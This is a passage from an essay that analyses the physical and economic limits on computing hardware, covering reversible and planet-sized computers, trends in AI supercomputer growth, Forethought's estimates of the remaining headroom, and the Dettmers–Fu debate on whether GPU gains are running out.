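Sandberg measures this with a ratio, S, the time a signal takes to cross a system divided by the time of one basic operation. He estimates that S is about 1 for the human brain, 3 for the Internet and 0.001 to 0.01 for a 1999 microprocessor. The reversible sphere would have an S of about 0.7, close to the brain's. Because its elements are slow, it would be far better coordinated than de Garis's version. As the sphere's radius r increases, the crossing time grows faster than the flip time, so S grows as √r.

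Reversibility, like light delay, makes it harder for processors to coordinate. In the second part of *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), Earley compares two reversible processors that have to exchange information to wagons on crossing tracks, where neither can pass unless both reach the crossing together. A Brownian processor that arrives early can't stop and wait, because waiting for an unknown time and then discarding the record of how long it waited is irreversible. Instead, it drifts back and forth until the other arrives.

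If the bias is b, each processor is near the crossing only about a fraction b of the time, so both are there about b² of the time. The speed of independent computing is therefore proportional to b, while the speed of communication is proportional to b². If the 500-metre sphere were a Brownian machine whose atoms attempted a step every femtosecond, b would be around 10^-10. An atom would take microseconds to make one net step forward but hours to synchronise with another atom. The total rate of such exchanges would be about the same as that of an irreversible computer.

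Earley suggests giving more energy to a small group of processors that need to communicate, while the others work alone. In the sphere, roughly one atom in several billion could belong to this group at any moment. The computer could avoid the penalty if each part's arrival time could be predicted exactly, but she argues that thermal noise makes this impossible. Programs that divide into long independent tasks would therefore suit a large reversible machine best.

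### Planet-sized computers

Gravity would limit a computer's size even if heat did not. Sandberg estimates that a diamond sphere would start to collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Stronger structures could be larger, but Earley calculates that a solid sphere with the density of water approaches collapse into a black hole at a radius of about 4 x 10^11 metres. Beyond that size, the fastest computer would be a hollow shell. Its computing rate would at first grow as r^(3/2), where r is the radius, and eventually only in proportion to r.

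Sandberg sketched a computer called Zeus, a mostly diamond sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius with 1.8 times the Earth's mass. It runs reversible logic at 4 K. Erasing a bit takes little energy at that temperature, but such a cold surface radiates very little heat, so the entire sphere can give off only 10^10 watts. That allows 2.6 x 10^32 erasures a second, fewer than the 500-metre sphere can perform with irreversible logic at 300 K and much stronger cooling.

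Connections would fill most of Zeus. Sandberg gives each processing node 100 links and makes only one link in 100 long-distance, but these still take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. He therefore puts the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, where they are easier to cool, and fills the interior with optical links. His total of 5 x 10^37 nodes is too high, because only about 5 x 10^28 nodes of the size he gives would fit in that layer. His estimate of 10^49 operations a second should be nine orders of magnitude lower too.

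A second design, Uranos, is a swarm of machines surrounding a star, as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun. Spreading out gives it far more power and cooling, enough for 7.9 x 10^45 bit erasures a second, about 3 x 10^13 times as many as Zeus. But a signal between distant parts takes 660 seconds on average, compared with a few hundredths of a second to cross Zeus. Sandberg suggests combining the two, with cold, compact machines for storage and a hot, scattered swarm for work that erases many bits.

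Long delays don't necessarily prevent such a machine from working. Sandberg points out that the brain handles fast reactions in local circuits, while slower processes coordinate them. A larger mind could have more levels of coordination. But if it had to act as a single unit as quickly as a human mind does, within a few hundred milliseconds, it could extend at most about 30,000 kilometres.

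## What hardware limits imply for the growth of AI

The largest AI computers of 2026 fill a few large buildings and draw about a gigawatt. They are far too small for gravity or light-travel time to limit their speed. How fast they grow depends on how much money and electricity their owners can get, and on how much computing the chips deliver per dollar and per joule.

### Where the growth has come from

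Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance at 16 bits | 2.5 times |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 times |
| Power | 2.0 times |
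| Hardware cost | 1.9 times |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 times |

Better chips account for less of the growth than the half they first appear to, because each new chip also uses more power and costs more. Dividing the growth in power and cost by the growth in chip numbers shows that the average chip drew about 1.25 times as much power each year as the year before and cost about 1.2 times as much. Performance for the same power rose by only 1.34 times a year, and for the same money by about 1.3 times.

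Growth factors multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit among them is by their logarithms. On that measure, extra spending and electricity contributed about 70% of the growth, and chips that did more with the same money or power contributed about 30%.

Better chips explain even less of the growth when we compare two individual machines. Summit, a US government computer, led in 2019, and Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, led in March 2025. Colossus was 57 times as fast, but it needed 23 times the power and cost 35 times as much. Performance per watt therefore rose by a factor of 2.5 in about six years, and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.6. The costs are rough because governments often get bigger discounts than companies, and Pilz and colleagues expect their estimates to be within a factor of three of the truth.

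Lower precision and longer training runs also increased the computing used to train the largest AI models. The leading company-owned systems became 2.7 times as fast each year at 16 bits, or 3.0 times as fast when each system is measured in its fastest format from 8 to 32 bits, so shorter numbers added a factor of about 1.1 a year. The largest training runs lasted 1.4 times as long each year. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2, the yearly growth factor for the computing used to train the largest models between 2018 and 2024.

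Longer runs thus contributed slightly more than energy efficiency did, but run length can't keep growing. If it grew at the same rate, the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months. A developer who waited a few months could start with better chips and software and still finish first.

### The figures for 2026

According to *AI chips*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has kept growing at about the same pace since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they aren't statistically significant. NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

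Other measures give higher rates because they cover different periods or quantities. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of all AI chips had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. It also estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an error range of fourfold to sixfold.

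Growth in the computing power of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, came from the same mix of more chips and better ones. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled. Each chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful on average, and the increase in the number of chips accounted for about 70% of the growth.

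The biggest sites have grown faster than the rest. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends and forecast that the leading system in June 2026 would match 500,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and need 600 megawatts. In 2026, Epoch AI listed an Amazon site in New Carlisle, used by the AI company Anthropic, as the largest known. It had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and needed 1.1 gigawatts, which is 1.4 times the computing power and 1.8 times the electrical power in the forecast.

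The New Carlisle site needs about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.5 for Colossus in 2025. All of its lead over Colossus came from size. However, one site is weak evidence about a trend, and the site's power capacity may exceed what it uses.

### The Forethought estimate

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask how much growth remains if physics is the only limit. They wrote it for the research group Forethought and call it a rough note. They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better software, and separately estimate the room for improvement in chip technology, chip production and software.

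For chip technology, they start with the 200-fold margin that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, or about two orders of magnitude. They then calculate a more distant limit from the Landauer bound:

1. At the bound, a joule pays for about 3 x 10^20 bit erasures.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Allowing a little for intermediate results makes 10 erasures per FLOP.
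3. This gives 3 x 10^19 FLOP/J. Present chips manage about 10^13, so about 6.5 orders of magnitude remain, which they round down to 6 in their totals.

One estimate of how far chip production could grow uses energy as the limit. In early 2025, it put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3% and suggested that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, an increase of about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

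For software, they estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. They compare this with 10^29 FLOP to train "GPT-6", by which they meant a hypothetical model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, not the system OpenAI has since released under that name. If the two were equally capable, the brain would learn with five orders of magnitude less computation. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because machines could learn from better data than people do and use better algorithms than the brain's. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

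They then add up these figures for three kinds of "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. Better software alone gives 13 orders of magnitude. Better software and chip designs give 19. If AI and robots also build the factories and power plants, the total is 24 with energy captured on Earth and 33 with all the Sun's energy.

### Testing the six orders of magnitude

The figure of 6 for chips looks too high for ordinary logic because it leaves out most of the bits that a multiplier erases, the energy needed for reliability, and the wires.

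An ordinary circuit overwrites its intermediate results as well as its inputs. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues used has 16 AND gates and 12 adders. An 8-bit multiplier of the same design has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, and each adder has two outputs, so the circuit has up to 176 bits to overwrite. Even at the minimum heat of kT ln 2 per bit, overwriting all 176 releases about 18 times as much heat as ten erasures.

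Reliable switching requires even more energy. Ho and colleagues expected reliability to raise the energy of a switch to between 10 and 100 times the Landauer bound. If exact logic has to discard about 100 kT per bit, as one recent estimate suggests, each erasure releases about 144 times the bound. Together, the two corrections lower the efficiency limit from 3 x 10^19 FLOP/J to about 10^16 FLOP/J, which is three orders of magnitude above the efficiency of present chips.

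Wires reduce it further. Ho and colleagues include wires in their estimate for conventional chips, which converts to about 1.2 x 10^15 FLOP/J at 8 bits if energy rises with the square of precision. That is only about 120 times the 10^13 FLOP/J that Davidson and colleagues start from.

So conventional chips have two or three orders of magnitude of improvement left. To reach six, a circuit would have to recover the energy of nearly every switch and uncompute most of its intermediate results. Reversible computing therefore looks necessary for reaching the six orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues describe, though they mention it as something that could go beyond six.

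A 3,000-fold increase in world energy use, which is now roughly 20 terawatts, would equal about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Physics allows this, but it would mean covering much of the planet with solar panels, and panels waste most of the light that falls on them. AI has already used up part of the first hundredfold increase. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says AI was drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026, about as much as New York State. Even 20 gigawatts would be 0.6% of the roughly 3.5 terawatts that the world's power stations generate on average, which would leave only a 17- to 50-fold increase before AI reached 10 to 30% of that output.

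### How long each kind of growth could last

We can convert these margins into years by assuming that recent rates continue. The table uses the 2.7-year doubling time that Ho and colleagues report for energy efficiency and the yearly doubling that Pilz and colleagues found for power.

| Change | Factor | Assumed pace | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency reaches the conventional limit | 200 | Doubling every 2.7 years | 21 |
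| Chip efficiency gains 6.5 orders of magnitude | 3 million | Doubling every 2.7 years | 58 |
| Largest site grows from 1 GW to present world electricity generation | 3,500 | Doubling every year | 12 |
| All AI grows from 20 GW to 10% of present generation | 17 | Doubling every year | 4 |
| All AI grows from 20 GW to 30% of present generation | 52 | Doubling every year | 6 |
| World energy use grows 3,000-fold | 3,000 | 2% a year | 400 |

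These are illustrations, not forecasts, and nobody expects one site to use all the world's electricity. But growth in power will have to slow long before chips reach their physical limits. The last row assumes that energy use keeps growing at about its recent pace, whereas Davidson and colleagues expect robots to build power plants much faster than people do, and their energy estimate depends on that.

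If AI's power supply stopped growing, its computing power could grow only as fast as energy efficiency, or about 1.3 times a year. A tenfold increase would then take nine years, compared with two and a half at the present rate of 2.5 times a year.

AI could also shorten the times in the first two rows. Davidson and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI takes over research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML (which makes the machines that print chips), and the better chips then run better AI. If this halved the time for each doubling, conventional chips would reach their limit in about 10 years instead of 21. Better designers can't raise that limit, but they could speed up the search for something different, such as a practical reversible chip.

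Factories would still slow this loop. A large chip factory typically takes two to three years to build and equip, and longer to reach full output. TSMC takes five to seven years to go from development to large-scale production. An AI that finished a design in an afternoon would still have to wait for test chips, and a plant ordered in late 2026 would add few chips before 2029.

### Which limit comes first

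Pilz and colleagues think electricity will probably be the main constraint. If their trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They think the chips and the money could be found. Two million chips would be 1% to 27% of annual production by then, depending on how fast production grows. But no industrial site has used several gigawatts.

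Companies can get around part of this by splitting a training run across several sites, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an older forecast, estimated that a network of data centres across the United States could get 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for training runs of 2 x 10^28 to 2 x 10^30 FLOP. It also said that companies could get more power by paying for new power stations three to five years ahead.

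The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from there, it would reach the low end of that range in late 2027 and the high end in late 2030.

Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. A company willing to give up other uses of its machines for a few months could therefore train a much larger model without buying more hardware.

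Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw down savings. Lenders may be willing to fund the spending for a while, but hardware budgets can't keep nearly doubling every year for long unless income from AI grows about as fast.

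Chip supply is the third candidate. In its older forecast, Epoch AI identified two bottlenecks, advanced packaging and the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to the processor. It expected manufacturers to expand both enough for a training run of about 9 x 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects growth to slow appreciably from 2027. Cash flow figures make that date plausible, but chip sales data up to October 2026 don't yet show a clear slowdown.

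### Are the hardware gains nearly spent?

Tim Dettmers argues in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that chips have almost stopped improving. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and is known for methods that let AI models run with 4- and 8-bit numbers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can.

He first argues that a processor has to bring data from far away to the place where it computes, and that shrinking transistors improves computation much faster than it improves this movement. The memory caches on a chip, for example, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their contents are further from the processor. He says it would be easy to make a chip that performs 10^19 operations a second, hundreds of times as many as Rubin, but that most of this speed would be useless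 because the memory couldn't keep up.

He then claims that graphics processors (GPUs) reached their best performance per dollar in about 2018. Since then, he says, makers have added features that each give a one-time gain: 16-bit numbers, special circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects the gains from better arrangements of chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

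Dettmers holds that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, companies got that growth at roughly constant cost. Without that improvement, they have to pay exponentially more, so he expected scaling to continue for only one or two more years. He adds that a superintelligent AI wouldn't help much, because developing, making and testing new memory chips takes physical work and time.

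The evidence on Dettmers's claim about 2018 is mixed. Trends fitted by Pilz and colleagues imply that 16-bit performance per dollar grew about fivefold between 2019 and 2025. Summit's chips already had 16-bit arithmetic, matrix circuits and high-bandwidth memory, so those features can't explain the gain. But Colossus was only 1.6 times better than Summit per dollar, and by NVIDIA's specifications, Blackwell Ultra is only 1.25 times as efficient as the H100 at the same precision. Most of the recent headline gains do seem to have come from shorter numbers, as Dettmers says, but he seems wrong that nothing else improved.

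Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his essay, Fu accepts that the constraints are real but argues that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also points out that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips came into use.

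Fu expects another order of magnitude from better software and 4-bit training. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40%, the average that Pilz and colleagues assume, would double the useful speed, and moving from 8 bits to 4 would make the arithmetic two to three times as fast. Together that's a factor of four to six, which is near Fu's estimate and equals about one and a half to two years of growth at the present rate. Developers can make these gains only once, so the improvements Fu cites in reply to Dettmers would postpone the problem Dettmers describes without removing it.

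The two debated on a podcast in January 2026, and The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) summarizes their disagreement as one between the physical constraints on moving data and the performance that developers still leave unused, though both can exist at once.

Newer data support Fu's view of how much room is left. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that rates chips on memory and the links between them as well as on arithmetic. The index showed that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. The hardware had therefore become almost 1.8 times as useful for this kind of work per unit of arithmetic. This supports Dettmers' view that moving data is the bottleneck, but it also shows that chipmakers have been easing that bottleneck quickly.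 He expected such improvements to last until 2026 or 2027, so it is too early to tell whether his forecast is right.

### From operations to intelligence

In 2008, de Garis wrote that the best supercomputers were already close to his figure for the brain's speed but far from intelligent. He thought intelligence also required knowledge of how the brain's circuits work, which he expected to come from neuroscience with the help of nanotechnology.

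He was right that speed wasn't enough. Developers have made most of the progress since then by training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. Neuroscience inspired the basic idea of these networks, but developers didn't need a map of the brain to build them.

Software has also improved faster than chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Chip efficiency improves by about a third each year, which explains only a small part of that fall. Lower profit margins may also explain some of it.

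That makes it plausible that software has a long way to go, but the estimate of 13 orders of magnitude, which isn't based on a law of physics, is the least certain of Forethought's figures. The first 5 orders are the gap between machine and brain, assuming a model needs 10^29 FLOP of training to match a person. If a model the size of Grok 4 were enough, that gap would be 2.7 orders, and the midpoint of the estimate would fall from 13 to about 11. The other 4 to 12 orders are a judgement about how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

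The figure of 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime's learning matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP a second, over about 30 years. Grok 4's training used 500 times as much computation and an estimated 100,000 times as much energy. A 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, while Grok 4's training would have taken roughly 500 million kilowatt-hours at Colossus's efficiency and 40% of peak speed.

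How far chips are behind the brain in efficiency depends almost entirely on which estimate of the brain's computation we use. The table divides Carlsmith's estimates by the brain's 20 watts and compares the results with NVIDIA's Rubin, at about 1.7 x 10^13 FLOP/J, and with the estimated limit for conventional chips, 4.7 x 10^15 FLOP/J. Both chip figures are for 4-bit numbers, a precision that Ho and colleagues note is close to estimates of the brain's.

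| Brain, FLOP per second | Brain, FLOP/J | Compared with Rubin | Compared with the conventional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 x 10^11 | 34 times worse | 9,400 times worse |
| 10^15 | 5 x 10^13 | 3 times better | 94 times worse |
| 10^17 | 5 x 10^15 | 300 times better | About equal |
| 10^21 | 5 x 10^19 | 3 million times better | 11,000 times better |

The last row can't describe what the brain does, because it is above even the 3 x 10^19 FLOP/J that Davidson and colleagues calculated from the Landauer bound. It makes sense only as the work a computer might have to do to imitate the brain inefficiently.

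A chip can also match the brain's arithmetic with far less memory. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips passed a total of 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, or 15 million brains by that measure. But an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill more than a thousand times as much at one byte each.

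Dettmers argues that human brains have already reached a physical limit on intelligence, because a pregnant woman couldn't eat enough to support a larger brain in both herself and her baby. If he is right, the limit comes from what a body can support, so it doesn't apply to machines. The New Carlisle site, for example, has a power supply equal to that of 55 million brains.

His point about exponential resources is a better objection to de Garis, who wrote that a machine with 10^24 times the brain's speed could have mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. Each further step in AI ability has generally taken several times as much computing as the one before. If every step takes ten times as much, 24 orders of magnitude give 24 steps. Those steps could still be large. By common estimates, training GPT-4, which could pass many professional exams, took about four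 orders of magnitude more computing than training GPT-2, which struggled to keep a page of text coherent.

Ten times as many chips can also run ten times as many copies of the same model. If the work divides into independent parts, such as testing thousands of candidate drugs in simulation, the copies can finish close to ten times as much in the same time. Extra copies hardly help with a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.
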